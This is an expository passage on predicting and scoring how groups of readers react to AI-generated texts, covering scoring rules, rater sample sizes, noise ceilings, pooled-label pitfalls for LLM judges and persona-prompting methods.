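When the model predicted how familiar raters would react to new texts, the raters' profiles improved its predictions a little and their ID numbers improved them much more. Using both was barely better than using ID numbers alone. For new raters, adding profiles was barely better than using the text alone.

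Orlikowski and colleagues suspected that the small gain for familiar raters came from recognising individuals. The intimacy data include only one Pacific Islander man aged 45–49 with a high school education or less, so his profile identifies him, whereas 16 White women aged 18–24 with a college degree share a profile. As the researchers expected, profiles helped most with raters who had a unique combination of traits, and gave no consistent benefit for those with common combinations.

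Raters' ID numbers also helped the model predict how opinions were spread, especially for texts on which raters disagreed most. A model that has learned how each rater tends to judge can predict disagreements that a shared profile would average out. But this only works for people whose earlier ratings are available.

Groups may still differ on average. Men and women did differ in the collection that Mehrotra and colleagues used, which is also the source of the Reddit ratings. Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether the model could predict each person's exact rating. In the invented example above, the best guess was 1 for both sexes, so a system could have perfect estimates of both groups' rates and still score no better on such a test. Their result is strong evidence against using a profile to imitate a person, but weaker evidence against using it to estimate a group's satisfaction rate.

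Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found almost the reverse of their own result: profiles improved predictions of individual ratings, while ID numbers made them less accurate than predictions from the text alone. The reason is unclear, but differences in the data or model design could be responsible. Profiles might also be more useful when raters come from different countries, which Orlikowski and colleagues couldn't test because all their raters came from one country.

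### Which groups should we use?

Fairness is the best reason to predict how demographic groups will react, even though a person's group reveals so little about their own reaction. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a random sample of 100 Americans choose one chatbot for everyone, based on the sample's average ratings. When all 100 were White, the population as a whole tended to do better than when the sample was representative, but non-White people did worse. The overall average doesn't show this loss, which matters even if race is a poor predictor of individual reactions.

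Demographic groups also make it easier to hold developers to account. Petrova and colleagues could weight their results to match the census, and an outsider could check whether a developer had surveyed enough people over 55. Censuses don't count groups defined by preference, such as people who dislike long answers. Demographic data are also easy to get. Orlikowski and colleagues used age, gender, race and education because all five of their collections recorded them. Aroyo and colleagues treat such traits as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly.

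People's values might be closer to the cause of a disagreement than their demographics are. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labelling by Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in which raters' attitudes to the subject mattered more than their demographics, though the study trained its models on only 600 examples. PRISM's participants mostly agreed that chatbots should be factual, fluent and helpful, giving these qualities average importance scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. Their scores for the importance of a chatbot reflecting their values averaged 54 and varied much more.

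But values can be hard to use. In PRISM, what people had said they wanted in a chatbot was only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. In HUMAINE, political affiliation, the closest thing to a values group, shifted the rankings about half as much as age did. Politics might matter more for an answer about immigration than for one about recipes.

Expertise can make a large difference. In DICES, a safety expert's label disagreed with the majority of ordinary raters on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. But these experts worked in-house and wrote guidelines for raters, so they may have been applying company policy more strictly rather than noticing dangers that others missed. The result is also weak evidence of how doctors and patients would differ over medical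 advice.

The evidence for groups based on taste is more indirect. The *JudgeProfile* experiment suggests it is sensible to sort readers by their priorities, but it had too few people to show whether readers form distinct groups. The success of ID numbers in *Beyond Demographics* also suggests that past ratings reflect something lasting about a person, which could be taste, strictness or a habit of using one end of the scale.

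Groups built from past ratings would probably predict new reactions better than demographic groups, but every reader would first have to rate a batch of texts. Researchers would need to test the groups on texts they hadn't used to form them, because people sorted by their ratings will automatically agree on those ratings. Prabhakaran and colleagues' ratio could then help compare different ways of grouping the same readers. For a horror story, a publisher could check whether horror fans agree with each other more than readers of the same age do, then shuffle the group labels to see whether the difference is larger than chance would produce.

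## How can a prediction be scored when there is no correct answer?

A condolence note has no correct rating, but a definite share of churchgoers would be content to receive it, and researchers can estimate that share by asking a random sample of them. They can then score a prediction of the share much as meteorologists score a 70% chance of rain. A single dry day doesn't show that 70% was wrong, but over many days the better forecaster gets the better average score.

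A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. Let q be the true group satisfaction rate for an output, and p the predicted rate. Pick one member at random, and set Y to 1 if that person is satisfied and 0 if not. The score is (p − Y)², so lower is better. Since Y is 1 with probability q, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

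The term (p − q)² is the forecast's error, which is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting the share they expect. Some plausible scores lack this property. If 60% of a group would be satisfied and we score forecasts by the distance between p and Y, a forecast of 100% has a lower expected distance (0.40) than a forecast of 60% (0.48).

The term q(1 − q) reflects how divided the group is, and no forecast can reduce it. A perfect forecast scores 0.25 when half the group would be satisfied and 0.09 when 90% would be (lower is better). A forecast of 70% for the second output is off by 20 points but scores 0.13, which is still better than the perfect forecast for the first. Raw Brier scores therefore make any predictor look worse on contested outputs, so comparisons between predictors are fair only on the same outputs and raters.

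### How many raters are enough?

With n randomly chosen raters, the observed rate has a variance of q(1 − q)/n. For a difference between two groups, the variances add:

variance of the gap = q_A(1 − q_A)/n_A + q_B(1 − q_B)/n_B

The table gives the square roots of these variances (the standard errors), in percentage points.

| Raters per group | One group, true rate 50% | One group, true rate 90% | Gap between two groups near 50% |
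|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 35 |
| 25 | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 7 |

Researchers would need about 200 raters from each group to measure a 10-point gap with a standard error of 5 points. Larger gaps require fewer raters. The 34-point gap between the 23 Black and 25 White raters of the "lynching tree" conversation is about 2.5 times its standard error of 13.5. But DICES has 350 conversations, and even if the two groups never truly differed, chance would produce about four gaps that large.

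Sampling error also affects the forecaster's score. If p is the forecast, q is the true rate and n is the number of raters, the expected squared distance between the forecast and the observed rate r is (p − q)² + q(1 − q)/n. With four raters, a perfect forecast for an evenly divided output therefore scores 0.0625 on average. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting r(1 − r)/(n − 1), which equals q(1 − q)/n on average. The corrected score can be negative for a single output, but its average over many outputs estimates the forecaster's true mean squared error.

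The same arithmetic can express a forecaster's accuracy as a poll size. A model that is typically off by 10 points on evenly divided outputs is about as accurate as a poll of 25 group members, and one that is off by 5 points is about as accurate as a poll of 100. Amin and colleagues build on a similar comparison between a model's bias and a small panel's noise. The arithmetic assumes that the raters are a random sample of the group. If churchgoers who do paid online surveys differ from other churchgoers, recruiting more of them won't correct for that difference.

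A noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given how few and how inconsistent the ratings are. If the true rates for a set of outputs were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, a perfect predictor's forecasts would correlate with the observed rates at 0.82 with four raters per output and at 0.96 with 25.

The ceiling is much lower for differences between groups. Suppose the true gap between two groups varies from output to output with a standard deviation of 5 points, and most rates are near 50%. With 25 raters from each group, a predictor that got every true gap right would have a correlation of only 0.33 with the observed gaps, and a researcher who hadn't calculated the ceiling might reject it. With 100 raters from each group, the correlation would be 0.58.

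Nobody knows the true rates, so researchers estimate the ceiling from the ratings. They randomly split each output's raters into two halves and correlate the two halves' rates across outputs. If that correlation is c, the ceiling for predictions scored against all the raters is √(2c/(1 + c)). In the four-rater example, c would be 0.5, which gives 0.82 again. Using c itself as the ceiling would be too low, because noise in both halves reduces c, while a good forecast may not be noisy.

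How often people contradict themselves matters for predicting individuals, but random splits don't measure it. If people depart from their usual preference one time in five, nobody can predict more than 80% of their verdicts.

### More outputs or more raters?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could get one rating for each of 1,000 outputs, or four for each of 250. If the team only wants a predictor's average score, more outputs are usually better. With N outputs and n raters for each, the variance of the average is roughly

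V_outputs/N + V_raters/(N × n)

where V_outputs is how much expected scores vary between outputs, and V_raters is how much scores vary between people rating the same output. The budget fixes N × n, so the team can reduce the total only by raising N. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found this pattern in evaluations of machine translation. Rankings of systems were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated half as many documents.

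The formula assumes that every rating comes from a different person. In practice, a few people usually rate many outputs each, so each person's habits affect many ratings. If the share of outputs that satisfies a person varies between people with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for a panel of four will typically be off by 10 points, no matter how many outputs its members rate. The typical error falls to 4 points for a panel of 25 and 2 points for a panel of 100.

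*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that the number of raters per item that made statistical tests most reliable depended on how the simulation modeled raters. By one of the paper's error measures, the best number for DICES was 40 when the simulation ignored raters' habits and 100 when it included them. For a collection of toxicity ratings, the best number rose from 9 to 20 when the simulation gave each batch of items its own set of raters. Using separate sets also increased the total number of ratings needed, because each batch's ratings reflected the habits of its particular raters.

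A single rating per output can't show whether people disagree about that output, and it is a poor basis for decisions about particular outputs. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, simulated a filter that allows or suppresses each output according to what the population thinks of it. Decisions based on a single rating were wrong for about 30% of items. When they simulated choosing between LLM judges, going from one rating per item to three helped more than any other change they tried.

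A team scoring predictions of group satisfaction rates might collect a few ratings on each of many outputs to compare predictors overall. On a smaller set of outputs, it might collect dozens of ratings per group to examine disputed outputs and differences between groups.

### Scoring a whole distribution

On a five-point scale, predicting a 4 for someone who gives a 5 is a smaller mistake than predicting a 1. The earth mover's distance takes this into account. It is the amount of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another, multiplied by how many points it moves. If P_k and Q_k are the shares of the two distributions at point k or below, then

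distance = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + |P₃ − Q₃| + |P₄ − Q₄|

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives an example with real ratings. Four men and four women rated how offensive they found a Reddit comment about male politicians who make laws about women's bodies. The men gave it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women gave it 1, 1, 3 and 5, so both groups averaged 2.5.

| Share of ratings at or below | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
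|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The differences add up to a distance of 1. To turn the men's distribution into the women's, we move half of it down one point, from 2 to 1, and a quarter of it up two points, from 3 to 5. Occhipinti and colleagues convert the distance into a similarity score by dividing it by 4, the largest possible distance on this scale, and subtracting the result from 1, which gives 0.75 here.

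The distance of 1 is weak evidence that men and women in general rate differently. If all eight ratings came from the same distribution, two random groups of four would still be about 0.83 apart on average.

Small samples also make vague predictions look good. A forecast that puts 20% on every rating contains no information about the comment or the group, yet its similarity is 0.78 to the men's ratings and 0.85 to the women's. It is closer to the men's ratings than the women's ratings are. It also beats Llama 70B, which scored 0.67 against the women's ratings in Occhipinti and colleagues' results when told to answer as a woman. A flat forecast is never very far from a scattered set of ratings, so if women's ratings are more scattered than men's, or just more numerous, a vague model may appear better at predicting women's ratings.

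With only one rater per group, the opposite problem arises. The colleagues who rated the joking condolence message gave it one 2, eight 3s and one 4. If we score forecasts against one colleague picked at random, predicting this exact distribution gives an average distance of 0.36, while predicting a 3 with certainty gives only 0.20, even though it is wrong. Squaring each difference before adding them up fixes this, because the correct distribution then scores 0.18 and the certain 3 still scores 0.20. The squared version, called the ranked probability score, is the sum of the Brier scores for "1 or below", "2 or below" and so on.

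Occhipinti and colleagues used two other checks. They kept one random rating per group for each text, so that no group's ratings were more spread out than another's, and counted how often a model's most likely rating matched the group's most common rating. These checks help rule out an advantage from vagueness, but neither shows whether a model predicts the spread of opinion correctly.

### Ranking and calibration

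The usual score for a system that flags contested outputs is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random contested output above a random uncontested one. Suppose the system gives three contested outputs scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and four uncontested ones 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The contested output scores higher in 10 of the 12 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score would leave it unchanged, so a high AUROC doesn't mean that an output with a score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of being contested. It also doesn't measure how many flags will be false alarms. Under the stricter definition, about 11% of MultiPref pairs were contested. A detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the others (typical of an AUROC near 0.88) would flag 266 pairs in every thousand, and only a third of them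 would be contested.

Noise in the labels also limits how well a detector can score. Suppose half of all outputs split people evenly and the other half satisfy 90% of people. If four people rate each output and we call it contested whenever they aren't unanimous, we will mislabel an eighth of the evenly divided outputs as uncontested and about a third of the others as contested. Even a detector that separated the two kinds perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.78 against these labels.

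Predicted rates should be calibrated as well as correctly ordered. Among the outputs for which a model predicts that 70% of a group will be satisfied, about 70% of that group's ratings should be favourable. Researchers need to check calibration separately for each group. In the first condolence example, a forecast of 60% for everyone is calibrated for the pooled audience but 30 points too low for churchgoers and 30 points too high for non-religious readers.

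Checking calibration takes relatively few ratings per output because errors average out across outputs. Fifty outputs with four raters each give 200 ratings, enough to measure a 70% rate to within about 3 points if the raters are different people. But a model can easily be calibrated without being useful. If churchgoers are satisfied with 65% of all notes, a model that predicts 65% for every note is perfectly calibrated for churchgoers but can't help anyone choose between two drafts.

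### Does the predictor know anything about the group?

A predictor can score well by recognising good writing that nearly everyone likes. To test whether it also captures differences between groups, researchers need to compare it with a forecast that gives every group the same approval rate for each output.

For the religious condolence note, with two groups of equal size, the best forecast that ignores the group is 60%, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Perfect forecasts of 90% and 30% would average 0.15. But that is an extreme difference between groups. If the true rates were 45% and 55%, ignoring the group would score 0.25 and perfect forecasts for each group would score 0.2475. A real ability to tell the groups apart would then improve the score by only 1%, which would be easy to miss in a small study.

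A more sensitive test uses the gap between the groups for each output. In the invented figures below, satisfaction is given in percentages and gaps in percentage points.

| Note | Churchgoers | Non-religious | Real gap | Gap predicted by model A | Gap predicted by model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious | 90 | 30 | +60 | +15 | +40 |
| Secular | 50 | 75 | −25 | +15 | −10 |
| Poem | 70 | 60 | +10 | +15 | +15 |

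Both models get the average gap of 15 points exactly right. Model A predicts only that churchgoers are easier to please, while model B also predicts which notes will please which group. However, model B underestimates how much the gap varies between notes. In a line fitted to the three notes, the real gap grows by 1.7 points for each extra point that model B predicts. A slope of 1 would mean that the predicted variation was the right size, a slope below 1 that it was exaggerated, and a slope near 0 that the predicted gaps had no relation to the real ones. The slope is especially useful with few raters, because sampling error in the real gaps lowers the correlation but doesn't change the slope on average.

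Even average differences between groups' ratings can reveal that a model relies on stereotypes. Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models rated emails as more polite when told to answer as Asian raters, but real Asian raters had found them less polite than average.

*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) showed that a model can come closer to each group's answers while getting the pattern of differences wrong. The paper compared two ways of getting a model to answer 193 World Values Survey questions as members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One told Phi-3, a small model from 2024, to answer as a member of the group. The other used OpinionGPT, a version of Phi-3 with a separate add-on for each group, trained on Reddit posts by its members. OpinionGPT's answers were closer to the real distributions for eight of the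 ten groups.

The researchers then tested whether the simulated answers were related to each other in the same way as the real ones. If the real groups that care most about family also have the most respect for authority, for example, the simulated groups should show the same link. They calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups and compared the results for real and simulated answers. OpinionGPT did worse on this test than the simple instruction, with a correlation of 0.09 to the real pattern against 0.16. Shuffling the real groups' answers separately for each question gave a baseline of about 0, and comparing random halves of the survey's respondents gave a ceiling of 0.999.

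So noise in the survey can't explain the poor results, although the ceiling doesn't measure how those results would change with a different ten groups. Ratings of stories or advice would have a much lower ceiling, because they usually come from far fewer people than the tens of thousands who answered the survey.

### How pooled labels flatter a model

Many studies check how well an LLM judge agrees with a merged label, usually the average or median rating, instead of using distributions. They compare this figure with how well the human raters agree with each other to decide whether the judge is as good as a person, but this comparison favours the model.

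Suppose each rating is the item's quality plus the rater's personal deviation, and the two have equal variance. Two raters' scores will correlate at 0.5. But one rater's scores will correlate at about 0.65 with the average of five others, because individual deviations partly cancel out. A model exactly as good as one human rater would therefore score about 0.65 against that average, and would seem better than a human if compared with the 0.5 correlation between two raters.

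He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, looked for this effect in three software engineering datasets in which people had rated code summaries, code readability, and commit messages (programmers' short notes explaining a change). To make the comparison fairer, they held out each human in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the rest. The table shows some cases in which a model seemed to do better than people, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

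| Ratings | Model with pooled label | Humans with each other | One human with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, all items | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| How well commit messages explain why, contested half | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Whether Python summaries cover the content, most contested 12% | 0.41 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The fairer comparison puts the human ahead on readability. For commit messages, it shrinks GPT-4's lead from 0.24 to 0.06, a difference that could be due to chance. It makes no difference for Python summaries, where GPT-4-turbo still seems far better than any person.

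He and colleagues traced much of that lead to how they had chosen the contested summaries. They had picked those on which all three raters gave different scores, so the raters were bound to agree poorly, while the model's scores played no part in the selection. To test the effect of this, they put a human rater in the model's place and picked the contested summaries using only the other two raters' scores. The human's lead was 0.39, compared with 0.30 for GPT-4-turbo under the same conditions, so an ordinary rater would also count as superhuman by this standard.

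Anyone who tests predictions on contested outputs could make this mistake. It is safest to have one group of people identify the contested outputs and another provide the ratings for scoring. When He and colleagues did this for commit messages, which had six raters each, GPT-4's lead fell to 0.03.

Across all items, the models scored below the held-out human in all nine comparisons, although the gap for readability could be due to chance. Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, were not consistently better than the older judges. These results are for technical writing with three to nine raters per item, but the arithmetic of pooling applies to any text.

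He and colleagues also propose a single score that compares a judge with individual ratings, on a scale where 0 matches random scoring and 1 matches the agreement between people. It gives more weight to items on which people agree. An item that three people rate 1, 3 and 5 gets no weight, because their ratings differ from each other more than random scores would differ from them. This weighting makes sense for testing whether a judge can recognise quality, but it would be a bad way to score predictions of contested outputs, since it excludes the most contested ones.

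### When several ratings are defensible

Even the raw ratings can mislead if raters had to pick one answer when they thought more than one was reasonable. Suppose 40% of people in each of two populations call a comment toxic. In the first, those 40% firmly believe it is toxic and the other 60% firmly disagree. In the second, 20% firmly believe it is toxic, 40% could accept either answer and split evenly, and 40% firmly disagree. The share who could accept "toxic" is 40% in the first population but 60% in the second.

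Guerdan and colleagues proved that no analysis can recover these shares from single answers alone, even if raters never make mistakes. The rating task has to let people record every combination of answers they consider reasonable. For a yes/no question, researchers could add "maybe" and tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. In the simulations, one rating per item with such an option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

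Forced choices are especially misleading when people and models choose differently when in doubt. For example, people and a model might both accept either answer for the same 40% of comments and agree firmly on the rest. If people say "not toxic" when in doubt and the model says "toxic", they will appear to disagree on 40% of comments. A model with worse judgment that also says "not toxic" when in doubt could get a higher agreement score.

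The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) tested nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices, where raters must pick one answer, performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using all the answers that raters considered reasonable. The usual loss may be much smaller.

The earlier version has a more extreme example, from a dataset of online comments that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one answer. Guerdan and colleagues had to guess what share of the people who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic". Mistral Small, a 2024 model, matched people's decisions about which comments to suppress 6% of the time assuming none would have, and every time assuming 40% would have.

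Satisfaction ratings could have the same problem. To measure a group's satisfaction rate, researchers need to ask people about each note separately, rather than ask which of two is better, and let them say they are unsure.

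## How can a model be asked how a group will react?

Rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change a person's. The table shows seven ways to ask a model how regular churchgoers would react to the religious condolence note ("Your mother is with God now, and we are praying for you"). The replies are invented.

| Way of asking | Prompt, given with the note | Reply | What it estimates | Calls |
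|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompting | "You are a regular churchgoer. Would you be content to receive this note?" | Yes | One imagined member's verdict | 1 |
| Perspective-taking | "What percentage of regular churchgoers would be content to receive this note?" | 85 | Group satisfaction rate | 1 |
| Stated distribution | "What percentage of regular churchgoers would give this note each rating from 1 to 5?" | 2, 4, 9, 30, 55 | Full distribution | 1 |
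| Token probabilities | The persona prompt | Yes 0.999, No 0.001 | The model's chance of giving each answer | 1 |
| Repeated sampling | The persona prompt, many times | 50 yes, 0 no | The same chances, by counting | 50 |
| Simulated panel | The persona prompt, with a different churchgoer described each time | 96 yes, 4 no | Group satisfaction rate, if the personas vary as real people do | 100 |
| Direct question | "Which groups of readers would object to this note, and why?" | Non-religious readers, because it assumes a belief in God | Likely between-group splits | 1 |

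Models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and they calculate a probability for every possible next token. *Adaptive Querying with AI Persona Priors* (2026) points out that many leading models don't offer access to these probabilities. The other six methods need only the text of the reply.

Even a perfect imitation of a typical churchgoer wouldn't reveal the group satisfaction rate, because the typical member would be satisfied and answer "yes" whether the rate was 60% or 90%. With the perspective-taking question, Amin and colleagues asked both people and models for the rate itself. If a model states the distribution of the group's ratings, the rate is the sum of the shares for ratings of 4 and 5, and the remaining shares show how strongly the other members object.

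### How much does the wording of a persona matter?

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, collected persona prompts from 47 papers and sorted them by two features. One was how the prompt introduced the role: "You are a Hispanic woman", "Think of a Hispanic woman", or a short interview in which the interviewee states her identity. The other was how it conveyed that identity: an ordinary description, a form-like entry such as "a person of gender 'female'", or a title and surname such as "Ms. Garcia". The researchers tried the nine resulting types of prompt on five open models.

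The models wrote self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of gender and race or ethnicity. Some words set a group apart, such as "resilience" for Black personas, and prompts that used surnames or interviews produced the fewest of them. The wording of the prompt sometimes had a large effect. Every prompt was in English, but OLMo-2 32B wrote 99% of its self-descriptions in another language when told to "think of" a Hispanic person, and none when the same identity came up in an interview.

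The wording mattered less when the models answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys for eight of the groups. For OLMo-2 7B, the best of the five, the average earth mover's distance from the real groups' answers was 0.14 with "You are…" and 0.12 with the interview, compared with 0.25 for random answers. The interview format helped four of the five models, but it also made some models more likely to refuse the writing tasks or answer them as an AI. With some combinations of prompt and group, Gemma 3 27B did one or the other every time.

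None of these tasks involved reacting to someone else's text, so the interview format may not be the best choice for condolence notes. Surnames don't help describe a churchgoer or a horror fan. It seems safer to try several wordings and report how much the results vary. If the estimate is 60% with one wording and 85% with another, neither figure is very reliable.

### Describing a group or acting as its members

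*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways to get a group's opinions from a model. The model can state the percentage of the group that would choose each answer, it can write a string of 30 answers as if from 30 members, or researchers can read its token probabilities for the answer options. The comparison used 100 questions from US opinion surveys, 100 from international surveys, and a new set of ratings in which 346 people said how likely they were to read each of 26 books from a pool of 235. The groups included Democrats, women and the populations of different countries.

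The error measure was total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and real shares. If 90% of a group would say yes and a model predicts 80%, the distance is 0.10. Unlike the earth mover's distance, it does not depend on how far apart the ratings are.

| Model | Stated percentages | String of 30 answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
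| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities did worse than giving every answer an equal share, which uses no information and scored 0.363. The strings were at some disadvantage, because even 30 random draws from the real distribution would differ from it by 0.115 on average.

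A simpler test suggests that lack of knowledge wasn't the main problem. Meister and colleagues told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked them to simulate a flip. The models' token probabilities for heads were often far from the figure in the prompt, but the percentages they stated and the strings of 30 flips they wrote were much closer.

Of the three sets, the book ratings are the most like an audience's reaction, and models predicted them less accurately than answers to the US survey questions. When told to simulate Democrats, the models predicted on average that 13% would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25% "very likely". The real figures were 33% and 12%. Showing the models how the same group had answered five similar questions greatly reduced this error.

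These models are now old, but the gap between describing and simulating has persisted in later ones. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It answered A in all 200 calls. They then gave it 100 survey questions and compared two ways of estimating the US public's answers. Polling 100 personas gave estimates with an average total variation distance of 0.46 from the public's actual answers. Asking once for the percentages gave a distance of 0.22, with a hundredth of the calls.

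The personas failed partly because their answers hardly varied. When Jang and colleagues put the same question to the same persona 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, didn't solve this. In some tests, the model favoured one answer by odds of over a million to one. Turning those odds into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum available was 2.

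Training a model to follow instructions appears to make the problem worse. In the OLMo-2 family, the average distance from the requested distributions rose from 0.24 before this training to 0.44 after its last stage. Shuffling the answer options and rephrasing the question between calls reduced the error of GPT-4o's personas from 0.46 to 0.36, but this was still much worse than asking for the percentages.

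*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar advantage on data that included hate speech labels, emotion labels and HelpSteer2's chatbot responses. It compared a stated share with ten sampled answers in 120 settings. In 95% of those settings, the stated share was better at tracking which items people disagreed about. Sampling was usually better at identifying the majority label, but its prompt had asked for the most likely human label, so it was already aimed at the majority.

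Stated percentages tend to be too evenly spread, which is the opposite fault to simulated answers. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured this on World Values Survey questions using entropy, which is higher when answers are more evenly spread. The average was 0.77 for people, 0.83 to 0.87 for three models' stated percentages, and 0.17 to 0.51 for the models' token probabilities. Of the 66 countries and regions, Mongolia was the second-closest match to one model's percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text and the prompt didn't mention a country. The match was close because Mongolians' answers happened to be spread almost evenly, as the model's percentages were.

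Liu and colleagues also found that the most likely answer differed between the two methods on 37% of questions. They propose blending the two distributions so that the result keeps the answer the model would actually give. Blending raised the average distance from human opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. It may be worthwhile for studying how a model behaves, but the stated percentages are better for predicting an audience's opinions.

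### Why token probabilities are ambiguous

Like any other forecast of 50%, a token probability of 50% could reflect a divided group or a lack of knowledge. Even an ideal forecaster's probability would mix these two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose we ask whether a randomly chosen churchgoer would be content with a note. If q is the true satisfaction rate, which the forecaster doesn't know exactly, the probability p of "Yes" should be the average of the possible values of q. The uncertainty about one person's answer then has two parts:

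p(1 − p) = average of q(1 − q) + variance of q

The first part is expected disagreement among churchgoers, and the second is uncertainty about the rate. If the forecaster is sure that the rate is 50%, the parts are 0.25 and 0. If the forecaster thinks 10% and 90% are equally likely, the parts are 0.09 and 0.16. In both cases p is 50% and the total is 0.25, so we can't recover the parts from p. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point about the spread of models' outputs in general.

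The wording of the question changes the mixture. If we ask whether *most* churchgoers would be content, a forecaster who is sure that 60% would be should give "Yes" a probability of 100%. That answer no longer shows that 40% would not be content. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) describes a related problem with checking a model's confidence against the majority label. On items where people split 60/40, a model that correctly predicted the split would look underconfident, because the answer it gave 60% would match the majority every time.

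Training that favours a single answer also distorts real token probabilities. Lutz and colleagues found that, in the survey task, Llama 3.3 70B gave one option a probability above 0.999 in 88% of cases. It was good at identifying each group's most common answer, but its near-certainty did not indicate how many people would give that answer. A chatbot may also begin its reply with "Certainly" or "Sure", so the first token may not be an answer.

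Repeated sampling doesn't avoid these problems, because it estimates the same probabilities by counting. When Lutz and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from OLMo-2 7B, the counts closely matched its token probabilities. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had four models label the emotion in each of 2,000 Reddit comments 40 times. The spread of a model's labels was only weakly correlated with the spread of people's labels (0.20 to 0.24). The researchers stress that people disagree because they perceive emotions differently, while repeated samples differ because the model picks its words partly at random.

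Asking the model for a range as well as a percentage would separate the two kinds of uncertainty, but the ranges also need to be checked. If a model gives 90% ranges for many notes, about nine in ten of those ranges should contain the rate that a large survey finds.

### Panels and objections

In a simulated panel, the model answers the question as many different personas. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes two ways to combine their replies. The researcher can have each persona pick one answer and count the picks, or have each persona give a probability for every answer and average the probabilities. Averaging keeps some of the uncertainty that a forced choice would hide.

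Different profiles don't guarantee different opinions. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), models judged how likely conclusions were, and their answers varied less than people's even when each of 30 samples had its own persona. Jang and colleagues also tried matching their personas to the demographics of the survey respondents, but this didn't reduce the error. A panel of 100 personas is therefore not equivalent to a poll of 100 churchgoers, which would have a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Personas from one model share its mistakes, so adding more personas won't cancel those mistakes out.

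A panel of different models makes more varied errors than a single model. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models and three trained people classify political texts from 14 studies. The models disagreed most about the texts that divided the people. Disagreement among models could therefore help find ambiguous texts, but if 9 of 13 models approve of a note, we can't conclude that 69% of churchgoers would.

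Asking a model directly who would object is the only one of the seven methods that doesn't require choosing the groups in advance. The answer may include readers the writer hadn't thought of, and the reasons given may suggest a revision. But it doesn't show whether 5% or 70% of non-religious readers would object, and it may miss disagreement within a group. A model can probably invent an objection to almost anything, so it is worth asking the same question about a note that nearly everyone likes. If the list of objectors is just as long for that note, its length is a poor indicator of whether a note is contested. A sensible next step is to ask what percentage of each named group would object and check those figures against real readers.

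### When the model wrote the text itself

The model that predicts the reaction often writes the note too. If it predicts before writing, it can consider only the notes it might write. Suppose it is equally likely to write the religious note, which satisfies 90% of churchgoers, or the secular one, which satisfies 50%. Its best forecast is the average, 70%, which will be 20 points off whichever note it writes. That forecast could help a user decide whether to give clearer instructions, but not which draft to choose. It also stays in the conversation, where it may influence what the model writes.

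After writing the note, the model can base its forecast on the actual text, but if it forecasts in the same conversation, the note appears as its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested the effect of this on factual questions. Models saw the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and were then asked how confident they were that it was correct. Across six open models answering multiple-choice questions, average confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on the confidence measure. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

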